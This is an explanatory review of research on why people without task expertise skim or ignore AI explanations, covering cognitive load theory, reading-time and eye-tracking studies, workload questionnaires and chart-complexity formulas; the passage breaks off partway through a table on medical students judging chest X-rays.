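# Why people without task expertise dismiss demanding AI explanations, and what is known about explanation load

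## What are task expertise and explanation load, and what counts as dismissing an explanation?

Many AI systems give reasons for their advice. A medical system may shade the part of an X-ray that most affected its output, and a chatbot may add a paragraph supporting its answer. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build such explanations so that people can follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many people seem to give these explanations little attention. A common account is that someone who knows little about the task has to work hard to follow the explanation and still cannot judge it, so she goes by the answer alone.

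### One prediction, explained several ways

Suppose someone who knows nothing about forestry has to decide whether spruce and fir are the main trees in a patch of mountain forest. Wang and Yin (2021) asked participants this question in *Are Explanations Helpful?* Each participant guessed, saw an AI's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

UCI's *Covertype* (1998), a public dataset, shows the kind of data such a prediction rests on. It describes 581,012 cells of land in northern Colorado, each 30 metres square, by features such as elevation, slope, soil type and distance to water. Spruce and fir are the main trees in about 36% of the cells, according to the counts in UCI's *Forest CoverType* (1998), another description of the same data.

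In an invented example, the AI puts the chance of spruce at 80%, and a bar chart beside the answer shows how each input contributed. The chart starts from a baseline of 36%, roughly what the AI would predict for an average cell. The high elevation adds 38 percentage points, the soil type adds 11, and the steep slope subtracts 5 (36 + 38 + 11 − 5 = 80). A feature-based explanation like this one shows which inputs pushed a prediction up or down, and by how much. SHAP, a widely used method, produces such charts by dividing the difference between the average prediction and the current one among the inputs.

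The same prediction could come with a quite different explanation:

- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the AI to decide otherwise. At 2,700 metres instead of 3,200, say, the answer would have been lodgepole pine.
- An explanation by similar past cases shows the cells in the training data that most resemble this one, perhaps three high, steep plots that all turned out to be spruce.
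- A rule gives a condition and a result: above 3,000 metres on this soil, predict spruce.
- A written rationale makes the case in ordinary prose, composed for the reader.
- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. It can run far longer than a rationale and may include ideas that the model later drops.

Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separates local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which cover the whole model. A global chart might rank elevation as the most important input, and would be the same for every cell. Wang and Yin compared four types of explanation: feature importance charts, feature contribution charts, nearest neighbours (similar past cases) and counterfactuals.

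All of these give information about the prediction, but the reader mostly has to know already whether spruce grows at 3,200 metres in Colorado.

### Knowing forests, knowing AI and reading charts

Task expertise, or domain knowledge, is knowledge of the subject a decision is about. In the Colorado data, spruce and fir dominate the wilderness area that probably has the highest average elevation, while the lowest area tends to have Ponderosa pine, Douglas-fir and cottonwood. A local forester knows this without a dataset and can quickly see that the elevation bar points in a sensible direction.

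AI background is training in or experience with AI systems, whatever the task. A data scientist who knows nothing about forestry may still know what the bars mean, including that a long bar shows an input's weight in the model and does not prove that the input makes spruce grow. Reading the chart correctly is another skill, and the forester could easily misread a bar that extends left of zero.

For the claim about effort and knowledge, a lay user is a person who uses an AI system without training in the task it advises on. The data scientist is therefore a lay user when the question is about forests. Studies often blur this distinction, because "non-expert" can mean someone who lacks any one of these kinds of knowledge. Comparing practising doctors with computer science students, for example, would change both task expertise and AI background, in opposite directions.

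Wang and Yin were more careful than that, since their entry survey asked separately about task familiarity, technical literacy and algorithm literacy. Their main comparison, though, is between two tasks, predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend and predicting forest cover. In a pilot study, 83% of participants reported more prior knowledge of the first task. But people can feel familiar with a task, for example from following crime news, without having a criminologist's expertise. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides perceived familiarity.

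### Where the load comes from

Explanation load is the cognitive load, a concept from educational psychology, of reading, understanding and applying an explanation. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, trace cognitive load theory to experiments of 1982 and its first full statement to 1988. The theory starts from the premise that working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, can deal with only a few new items at a time, while long-term memory has no such limit. Most important for explanations, the limit on working memory effectively disappears when a person has already learned the material and can draw it from long-term memory.

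Psychologists still disagree about how many items a person can hold in mind at once. An influential early estimate was about seven, and later estimates were three or four. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* says that how to define and measure the limit is debated. In experiments that *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews, people who could not silently rehearse what they had seen recalled about three chunks, however long the list. A chunk is a unit that a person holds in mind as one item, and it may contain a lot of information.

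Chess experiments showed how much a chunk in memory can hold. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With around 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The study had only three players, and the master was out of practice. Gobet and Clarkson ran a similar experiment with twelve players in *Chunks in expert memory*. In most cases the players recalled no more than three chunks, but when they worked on a computer display, a master's chunk could hold up to 15 pieces. Expertise seems to make chunks bigger without greatly increasing how many a player can recall.

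Something similar plausibly happens with the forest chart. A forester may take in "3,200 metres, steep, this soil" as one familiar kind of high slope. A lay user sees three unrelated values, and one of them may be only a code, because the dataset numbers its soil types from 1 to 40, based on the Forest Service's land units. The results with random boards also suggest that the forester's advantage should hold for the parts of an explanation that are about forests and shrink for the parts that are about the model, such as the 36% baseline. This is an inference from chess and would need its own test.

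Load depends on how the items relate to each other as well as on how many there are. A student can learn the symbols of the chemical elements one at a time, in any order, so the list is long but not complex. An equation is more complex because its terms make sense only together. Cognitive load theorists use the term "element interactivity" for the extent to which a person must process items simultaneously to understand them. The forest chart is more like the equation. To check the elevation bar, the lay user needs the elevation, the direction and length of the bar, and some idea of whether that elevation is high for Colorado and which trees grow there. Then she has to weigh all that against soil and slope.

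A longer explanation is therefore not necessarily a harder one. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) examined more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about health and finance and found no fixed relationship between answer length and signs of difficulty. Those signs were repeated requests and requests for clarification, which show where a conversation ran into trouble but are only indirect evidence of how hard anyone was thinking.

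Sweller and colleagues divide load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, relative to what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as a legend on another screen or a soil code without a key. Older versions of the theory added a third type, germane load, which Sweller and colleagues now treat as the share of working memory devoted to intrinsic load rather than as an extra burden. A designer can cut extraneous load with a better layout, but can lower intrinsic load only by giving the person less to understand or by teaching them something. Even with a clear chart, a lay user might not know whether soil type 22 suits spruce.

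More knowledge does not always reduce load. *Can prior knowledge increase task complexity?* (Endres, Lovell and colleagues, 2022) discusses cases in which prior knowledge raises intrinsic load. In a hypothetical case, a forester might see interactions between slope and soil that a lay user would never think to consider. Support that helps novices can also become redundant for people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

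A larger difficulty is that the theory is about learning. Sweller and colleagues describe how students learn less under too much load. A person with an AI's answer in front of her can stop reading and take the answer, which a student in an experiment usually can't do. Cognitive load theory can explain why the chart is hard for her, but it does not by itself predict that she will give up on it.

### Unread and unused explanations

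Engaging with an explanation means reading it and using its content in the decision. A lay user dismisses an explanation if she leaves it unread, or if she reads it and then decides exactly as she would have without it.

The second form is harder for an observer to detect, because the person has spent time on the chart and may sincerely report having understood it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how", each of which can be shallow or deep. A lay user who learns from the chart that elevation counted most has shallow comprehension, but can still have no idea how to tell a good prediction from a bad one. Buschmeier and colleagues also warn that an explanation can produce a false impression of understanding. As a rough test, a user who would have given the same answer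 whatever the bars showed did not use the chart.

Dismissing the explanation is different from rejecting the advice. In the table, the AI answered "spruce" and the lay user had guessed "pine".

| | Accepts the AI's advice | Rejects the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not read the explanation** | Answers "spruce" because the AI did. If the trees are pine, this is overreliance. | Sticks with "pine" and never looks at the chart. If the trees are spruce, this is underreliance. |
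| **Reads it but does not use its content** | Looks over the bars, cannot judge them, and answers "spruce" anyway. If the trees are pine, this is overreliance. | Looks over the bars, decides that no computer can know a forest, and answers "pine". If the trees are spruce, this is underreliance. |

Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Any of the four cells can end in a correct answer, so dismissing an explanation is not always a mistake.

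Lay users probably fall more often in the left-hand column. Someone who knows nothing about forests has only a weak hunch of their own, so following the AI is a sensible default if it is usually right. This default fails when the AI is wrong, which is when the explanation was meant to help. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce errors from excessive reliance, and sometimes increased them. People may have dismissed the explanations, but the results would fit equally well if people had read them and found them convincing.

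### The claim as a chain

Vasconcelos, Jorke and Grunde-McLaughlin (2023) argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. They suggest that explanations have often failed to help partly because they did not make the AI's answer easy enough to verify. The common account extends this to task expertise: people who know little about the task disengage because reading an explanation takes them more effort and is less valuable to them.

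Each link needs its own evidence. An obvious way to test whether effort depends on task expertise is to give the same explanation to people who differ in expertise but are otherwise alike, and measure their effort. The chess results and cognitive load theory make it likely that effort differs with expertise, but neither involved an AI explanation.

People who know more about a task do not necessarily gain more from an explanation. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 (all the numbers in this example are made up). A lay user who always follows it gets 80 right. If reading the charts lets her catch four of the 20 errors but also leads her to reject four of the 80 correct answers, she still gets 80 right. A forester who catches 14 errors and wrongly rejects two correct answers gets 92. So far, the person with more knowledge gains more. But if the forester could have got 92 right from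 a map, with no AI at all, the explanation was worth nothing to her either, and a lay user who could learn even a little from it might have more to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes the baseline explicit in its reanalysis of two experiments, on detecting deceptive text and on judging sentiment, and finds that the tasks differ substantially in how much explanations add to what people can do without them.

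To test the last link, an experimenter would have to change the effort or reward of reading while holding knowledge fixed, and measure whether engagement changes. People skip explanations for other reasons too, such as trust in the system, lack of time or indifference to the outcome.

Wang and Yin conclude that the effectiveness of explanations differs greatly between tasks on which people have more and less expertise. This difference doesn't show that people with less expertise found the explanations demanding or dismissed them. They may have disengaged, but they may also have studied the explanations carefully and still been unable to tell whether the AI was right.

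## Do people read the explanations an AI gives them?

Researchers can measure whether people look at an explanation by timing them, tracking their eyes or logging their clicks. Some of the most detailed timings come from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to know how the format of an explanation affects trust in an AI, and assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. When they saw how little time many people had taken, they reanalysed the data to find out when people read the explanations.

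### Predicting who will drop out

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. For each of 15 students, participants looked at a table of grades, credits, family background and tuition payments and made a first prediction. They then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and participants got no feedback during the task.

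The analysis covers 283 people. Of these, 72 got the suggestion without an explanation, and the rest got a feature-based explanation in one of three formats: highlighting in the student's table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a text written by ChatGPT (74). One sample text is about 270 words long and goes from the exams the student had passed down to the mother's occupation.

The median final choice took 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the advice. These figures appear to cover all four groups, so they probably include people who had only the suggestion to read. After adjustment for the time spent on the first choice, people took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text.

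The typical participant in the text group probably read part of the explanation and stopped. For someone who spends ten seconds on the first choice and then finds that the AI disagrees, the model's coefficients give a rough estimate of 7 seconds for the final choice without an explanation and 28 with a text. This estimate leaves out the interaction terms, none of which was significant. The final choice takes about four times as long with a text, but a longer text takes longer even to skim, and most adults would need over a minute to read 270 words.

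Spillner and colleagues also tested the formats in two separate rounds, which weakens the comparison between them. In the first round, participants saw either no explanation or highlighting, with AI suggestions fixed in advance. The bar chart and the text came in the second round, which used a working model and a standard attention check that removed 8.7% of participants. Some of the gap between highlighting and the other two formats could therefore come from the change of system or from more attentive participants in the second round.

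### The instruction that 87% missed

In the second round, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the incorrect option. Of the people who had passed the standard check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

The 87% figure may overstate how many people don't read explanations. The instruction appeared only with the easiest of the 15 students, where every participant's first choice had been correct and the AI agreed with it, so nobody had a disagreement to resolve. Obeying it also meant giving an answer that contradicted the data, the AI and the participant's own judgement, so a few people may have read the instruction and ignored it.

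This finding fits poorly with the claim that people skip explanations because they lack knowledge. People missed the instruction in the case they were best able to judge for themselves, most likely because they thought they already had the answer. A test of the claim would put the instruction in a hard case and compare people who know a lot about student dropout with people who know little. The 87% figure doesn't show what either group would do in that case.

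The timings also suggest that people look longer when they have an open question. When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took only 54% as long over the final one as when it disagreed. Participants who took twice as long over the first choice also took about 18% longer over the final one. (Spillner and colleagues give 26%, but in their model that is the effect of a 2.7-fold increase in time on the first choice.) These results fit Beretta and Rinzivillo's argument in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) that people seek out an explanation when they expect to get something from it, such as a better decision.

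### Knowledge and reading time

Participants also rated their own knowledge of the domain. Each extra point on the scale went with about 6% less time spent on the advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% less to 5% more. If people skip explanations because they know too little, the time should have increased with knowledge. Over the whole scale, which Spillner and colleagues coded from −2 to +2, the interval runs from half the time to about a fifth more. The data therefore leave room for a small increase in reading time with knowledge, but not for a large one.

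This is evidence against the claim only within a narrow range of knowledge. None of the participants had a job that made them an expert in student support, so none was comparable to the forester. Many (108) were students, who may feel they know the subject well without ever having had to predict who drops out. A high rating here mostly distinguishes some lay users from others.

Reading time is also an ambiguous measure of whether people use an explanation. People with more knowledge might have more reason to read it but need less time to take it in, as a chess master needs only a glance at a familiar position. These two effects could cancel out, so reading times might not differ even if the more knowledgeable people used the content more. To detect that use, a researcher would have to ask people afterwards what they remembered, or change the content and see whether their decisions changed.

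AI background did not predict reading time either. It did make a difference to what people did with the advice.

### Who switched, and when

When the AI disagreed with the first choice, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The rates varied with format and with prior AI experience:

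| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI experience, all groups** | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| **No AI experience, all groups** | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| **AI experience, text explanation** | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| **No AI experience, text explanation** | 76.7% | 73.3% |

People spent longest on text explanations, but those without AI experience followed the advice almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. An explanation can therefore persuade people without helping them judge the advice. AI experience didn't reliably prevent this. With bar charts, experienced participants switched to wrong advice 59.0% of the time and to right advice 53.0% of the time.

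In the statistical model, the odds ratio for switching, compared with no explanation, was 6.5 for text, 4.9 for bar charts and 1.5 for highlighting, though the highlighting result could easily be chance. Spillner and colleagues say text and bar charts made people 6.5 and 4.9 times "as likely" to switch, but odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 30% of people would have switched with no explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 would raise that to about 74%, roughly two and a half times as many. The estimates are also very imprecise, with an interval for text that runs from about 2 to almost 22.

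In this task, participants seem to have lost little accuracy by skipping the explanations, so a participant who guessed that reading them wouldn't help was about right. Participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time and their final choices 72.3%, while someone who always followed the AI would have been right 73% of the time. Final choices made in less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, against 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Careful reading probably did not make people less accurate, since harder cases would take longer.

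### Where people look

Eye tracking can show whether someone spent 20 seconds looking at the explanation or at the student's grades, which timing alone can't. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of two drugs, saw an AI's recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation, and could then revise the doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

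The doctors noticed the unsafe recommendations. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of this difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, and with only 19 doctors, the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. These doctors had task expertise and faced the kind of error that explanations are supposed to expose, but they did not clearly turn to the explanations for help.

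Asking people whether an explanation was useful would not have revealed this. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, and Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between a doctor's rating of an explanation and how much they had looked at it.

An explanation can also draw people's attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a prototype that advises on hospital shifts. The shift plan received a median of 71.2% of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the AI's advice had no explanation, and 63.5% when it had one. The researchers suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but the same figures would appear if people had read the explanation and wrongly felt they could skip the check.

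The opposite happened when an explanation showed people where to look. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Half of them could open a card naming the region and the signs to check. When the AI was wrong, this half moved their gaze between its output and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3.

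They were also less likely to accept wrong advice without a recorded check (31.0% of cases against 37.5%). These figures are not fully comparable, because opening the card counted as a check and only one group had a card to open. Han and colleagues point out that eye movements do not show comprehension. Someone who keeps glancing back and forth may be comparing the advice with the image, or may just be unsure.

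### Explanations that people have to open

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a tutoring program that gives students hints about an algorithm. A button under each hint led to an explanation of up to six pages on why the program had chosen that hint. Of the 16 students using this version, seven (43.8%) ever opened an explanation, and only three went past the first page.

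That rate is probably lower than it would be for students in general, because Bahel and colleagues picked people who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), an earlier study of the same program, six people never opened the explanations. Bahel and colleagues put the group at 30, so about 80% opened them at least once. Those six had received only 1.5 hints each on average, so they had few chances to open an explanation. They said that the hint was already clear enough or that they hadn't wanted an explanation. None mentioned difficulty, but they could hardly have known how difficult the explanations were without opening one.

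People who open an explanation once may not keep reading it. Bahel and colleagues tracked the eyes of another 20 students, for whom the first page opened automatically with each hint. Students typically looked at the page for 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it appeared, but for only 0.8 to 5 seconds the fourth to sixth times. They may have got bored, or remembered what the page was for and had no need to read it again.

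Long reading times can also be misleading. Among the students who had to press the button, two spent far longer on the later pages than anyone else, at 171 and 227 seconds per hint, and both learned very little. Two students are too few to show that reading the explanations did harm. They may have been lost and looking for help in the wrong place.

Some people avoid an explanation because of what they might learn from it. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a real lender, using an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. In the main experiment, they allocated an interest-free $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, *Explanations on Mute*.

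Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the scores but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might mention race and gender. The difference shrank when Chan hid the demographic details. The explanations were equally hard to read under both pay schemes, so explanation load can't account for the difference.

### Paid participants and real users

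Spillner and colleagues wonder whether people on platforms like Prolific are suitable for this kind of research. Their participants seemed to try. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were right 65.5% of the time, not far below the rate of just under 70% for people who did the task in person in a laboratory. But accuracy doesn't show whether they read the explanations, because people can put effort into a prediction without reading the explanation that follows. Careless answers also had no consequences for students. A university adviser would have more at stake and might read more, but might also read less if they had many files to get through.

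There is less evidence from everyday use, and most of it is indirect. In *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, Lee, Logas and colleagues spent four weeks asking 60 people about adverts they had just seen while browsing. Participants wanted an explanation of the targeting for about 30% of the 4,251 adverts, often to check a suspicion about how companies had collected their data. Saying yes on a questionnaire takes little effort, so they would probably have clicked on and read explanations for fewer adverts than that.

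ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, worked with Blendle, a news service that picks articles for each user. They gave some users reasons derived from how the ranking algorithm worked, and others reasons from simpler hand-made rules. The two groups did not behave significantly differently. Users may have paid the reasons little attention, or both kinds may have served them equally well.

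The largest gap between what people are offered and what they open is in web search, though it involves cited sources, which let a reader check an answer but don't explain it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of users and found that they clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its results. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

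Many of these people presumably had a simple question and got their answer. A click rate can't distinguish a doctor who saw at once that the summary was right from a patient who doubted she would understand the source.

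## How is the effort of reading an explanation measured?

Researchers can measure how demanding an explanation is for a lay user by asking people how hard they worked, timing them, testing what they remember, or checking how much attention they have left for something else. These measures often disagree, and most cover the whole task, so researchers have to work out separately how much of the effort came from the explanation.

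### Asking people how hard they worked

The standard questionnaire is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index). Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on workload ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) lists the questionnaire's six scales as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance.

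In the original version, people also pick the scale in each of the 15 pairs that contributed more to their load. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it. Suppose a lay user has studied the forest chart and gives these ratings out of 100: mental demand 80, effort 70, frustration 60, poor performance 40, time pressure 30 and physical demand 5. The plain average is 47.5. If her weights in the same order are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted average is about 65. The plain average is lower mainly because it gives full weight to physical demand, which hardly matters for reading a chart.

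Many researchers skip the weighting because it takes time. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) discusses this "raw" version and a suggestion that a single overall rating would work nearly as well. Others change the scales. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used all six scales with seven points each, while *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of labels disclosing AI use in news articles, used three scales with ten points each. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider theoretical and methodological problems.

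A more basic problem for the claim about lay users is that people who dismiss an explanation can truthfully report that it took little effort. A short reading time is also ambiguous, because the explanation may have been easy or the reader may have dismissed it. One solution is to set a task that people can't do without the explanation.

### Timing people as they follow rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured this effort using rules about what an alien wants to eat, such as fruit and grains on a windy weekend. Participants saw the circumstances, the rules and a recommended meal, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. They had no prior knowledge of the alien's tastes, and a glossary showed which foods counted as grains, so everyone started from roughly the same point. In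 a parallel version, the rules matched symptoms to medicines.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger study by much the same team. Both studies varied the number of rules, the length of each rule, how often terms recurred and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. For example, one line might define the new concept "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule would then use it.

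In the 2019 study, each new concept added about 6 seconds, so going from one concept to five added about 24. Each extra line added about a second, so going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. Lage and colleagues summarise these effects as roughly 20 seconds for new concepts and 10 for length. Repeated terms had no reliable effect.

The ranking is less certain than those figures suggest. In the 2018 study, each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds. At that rate, eight extra lines would add 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as four extra concepts (18 to 34 seconds).

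In both studies, people were faster when the definition was written into the rule than when it had a name and a line of its own, even though this made the rules longer. They were 8 to 13 seconds faster in the later study and 12 to 15 seconds faster in the earlier one. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. The reader also has to find the definition, work out whether it applies and use the result in another line. Cognitive load theory predicts that this kind of interaction between elements will be hard.

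Lage and colleagues call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but a concept such as "windy" is new to the reader, unlike a chess master's chunks. A forester who already thinks in terms of high, wet slopes might not need a definition that a lay user would have to look up each time. The alien experiments can't test this, because they were designed to rule out differences in knowledge.

Complexity had little effect on accuracy. None of the effects was significant in the 2019 study, and the few significant ones in the 2018 study were small. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so those who found a set of rules hard could take longer and still get the answer right. The timings also come only from correct answers, so they leave out attempts in which people became confused and answered wrongly.

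The same explanation can be easy to use for one task and hard to use for another. In the 2019 study, the task mattered about as much as the rules themselves. For some questions, participants had to make the recommendation, and for others they had to judge whether a recommendation would still suit the alien if one circumstance changed. The second kind took 9 to 21 seconds longer and produced more errors.

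Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times. Lage and colleagues point out a possible reason unrelated to mental effort. People doing paid tasks online earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may dislike anything that slows them down.

### Counting the pieces of a graph

Estimating an explanation's load before anyone reads it would be useful. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to do this for charts that explain a model of Boston house prices. The model uses 12 features, such as the student–teacher ratio in local schools. In its most detailed form, it has a line graph for each feature, showing how the predicted price changes with that feature. The prediction is the sum of the contributions from all the graphs, so statisticians call this a generalized additive model, or GAM.

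A simpler model treats every relationship as a straight line and shows each feature as one bar. COGAM keeps curves where the shape matters, uses bars for other features, and drops features that contribute little.

To count the chunks in a curve, Abdul and colleagues count the points where it turns from rising to falling or from falling to rising, and add one. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and three chunks. The load of the whole display is a weighted sum:

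load = chunks in curved graphs + 1.83 × straight-line graphs + 0.686 × bars

In the study that set these weights, curved graphs averaged about 3.4 chunks each, so twelve of them have a load of about 41. If a designer simplifies the display to two curves with three chunks each, one straight-line graph and four bars, the load falls to 6 + 1.83 + 2.74, or about 10.6.

The weights come from the reading times of 305 people. Each person studied one of 27 displays, knowing it would disappear before the questions began. Abdul and colleagues modelled the logarithm of reading time, which rose by 0.039 for each chunk, 0.071 for each straight-line graph and 0.048 for each bar. If these are natural logarithms, the twelve-graph display would take about three times as long to read as the simplified one, although its load score is almost four times as high.

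The published weight for bars, 0.686, looks like a mistake. Dividing 0.071 by 0.039 gives roughly the 1.83 used for straight-line graphs, but dividing 0.048 by 0.039 gives about 1.2 for bars. The published weight is close to 0.048 divided by 0.071, which is the figure for bars over the figure for straight-line graphs. With a weight of 1.2, the simplified display has a load of nearly 13, still far below 41, but a bar adds slightly more load than one chunk of a curve, whereas in the published formula it adds less.

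The evidence for counting turning points is also weaker than the formula implies. Abdul and colleagues first estimated separate effects for the number of curved graphs and the number of chunks. Each extra graph made reading slower, but extra chunks in the same number of graphs made it slightly faster. The number of chunks per graph hardly varied, so the study could not easily separate the two effects. It provides stronger evidence for showing fewer graphs than for smoothing the ones that remain. The model also explained only 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time, even with participants' age and recall included.

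Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested the shape of the curves more directly. Their 57 participants rated the mental effort of single graphs on a nine-point scale, with 144 graphs in all. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning all the peaks and troughs in the curve:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

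The first kink adds 0.95 points to the predicted rating, and the twelfth adds only 0.11. A graph with six kinks has a predicted rating of 4.4, and one with 50 has 7.1. COGAM's count rises by the same amount with every turning point, so it probably overestimates the load of very jagged curves, which people may see as a single noisy line.

The formula explains 86.4% of the variation in the ratings, and a similar formula based on chunks explains 85.7%. The ratings are averages from at least 12 people per graph, and individual ratings are harder to predict. When participants chose the more demanding of two graphs, they picked the one with more kinks 75% of the time. Kruschel and colleagues had also removed the context from the graphs, which isolates the effect of shape but removes everything a person with task expertise could recognise.

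### When effort ratings and memory disagree

Abdul and colleagues then compared three displays of the house-price model: bars only, curves only and a COGAM mixture. They chose a mixture that was about as accurate as the curves and, by their formula, about as easy to read as the bars. To take part, people had to pass a chart-reading test, and each of the 398 who passed saw one display.

People read the mixture about as quickly as the bars and could reproduce it from memory about as well. They took longer to read the curves and remembered them less well. Yet the three groups rated their effort similarly, with an average of 5.77 out of 7. Abdul and colleagues suggest that this was because all three displays felt demanding and nobody had a second display to compare theirs with. In Kruschel and colleagues' study, each participant rated 32 graphs, and the ratings did differ between simple and complex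 graphs. Explanations may therefore differ in load even if groups that each see only one give similar ratings.

The memory results depended on the test. People who had seen the curves did worse when they had to redraw them, but all three groups were equally good at matching a graph to the right feature. Memory is also an odd test for an explanation that normally stays on the screen. Someone checking a house price can look back at the chart, so being able to use it matters more than being able to draw it afterwards.

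When participants got the display back and had to work out how much the price would change if a feature changed, the order reversed. Participants with curves made the smallest errors and those with bars the largest. People could read the change off a curve, but with bars they had to multiply, and some struggled with the arithmetic or with negative values. Curves were the hardest display to read and remember but the most useful for this question, so a designer who only minimised load would have chosen the wrong display.

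### Who is missing from the measurements

Most of these experiments removed a large share of the people who started them.

| Experiment | Started | Kept | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 600 | 452 (75%) | Practice questions |
| Lage and colleagues | 900 | 367 (41%) | Practice questions |
| Abdul and colleagues, setting the weights | 1,318 | 305 (23%) | Chart reading |
| Abdul and colleagues, comparing displays | 1,858 | 398 (21%) | Chart reading |
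| Kruschel and colleagues | 83 | 57 (69%) | Chart reading |

Lage and colleagues used tests to screen participants because, they say, many were rushing through to get paid, and including their times would have made difficult explanations look quick to read. Abdul and colleagues required a score of at least 80% on a chart-reading test so that poor chart skills would not distort the weights.

The COGAM weights describe roughly the most capable or careful quarter of those who tried. They largely leave out people who read charts badly or don't make the effort, who are the most likely to find an explanation too demanding. The load for a typical lay user is therefore probably higher. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users may not be able to interpret such explanations effectively. That may be too strong, since some people will have failed through carelessness, but AI explanations are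 meant to serve careless readers too.

### Explanations that make the task feel easier

The experiments so far measured the work of using an explanation, but in practice an explanation can also save work. There is little research on this in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites one study in which an explanation's size affected cognitive load, one in which its structure did, and only one on how load affects perceived usefulness.

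For *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. The students judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five types, then rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
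| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
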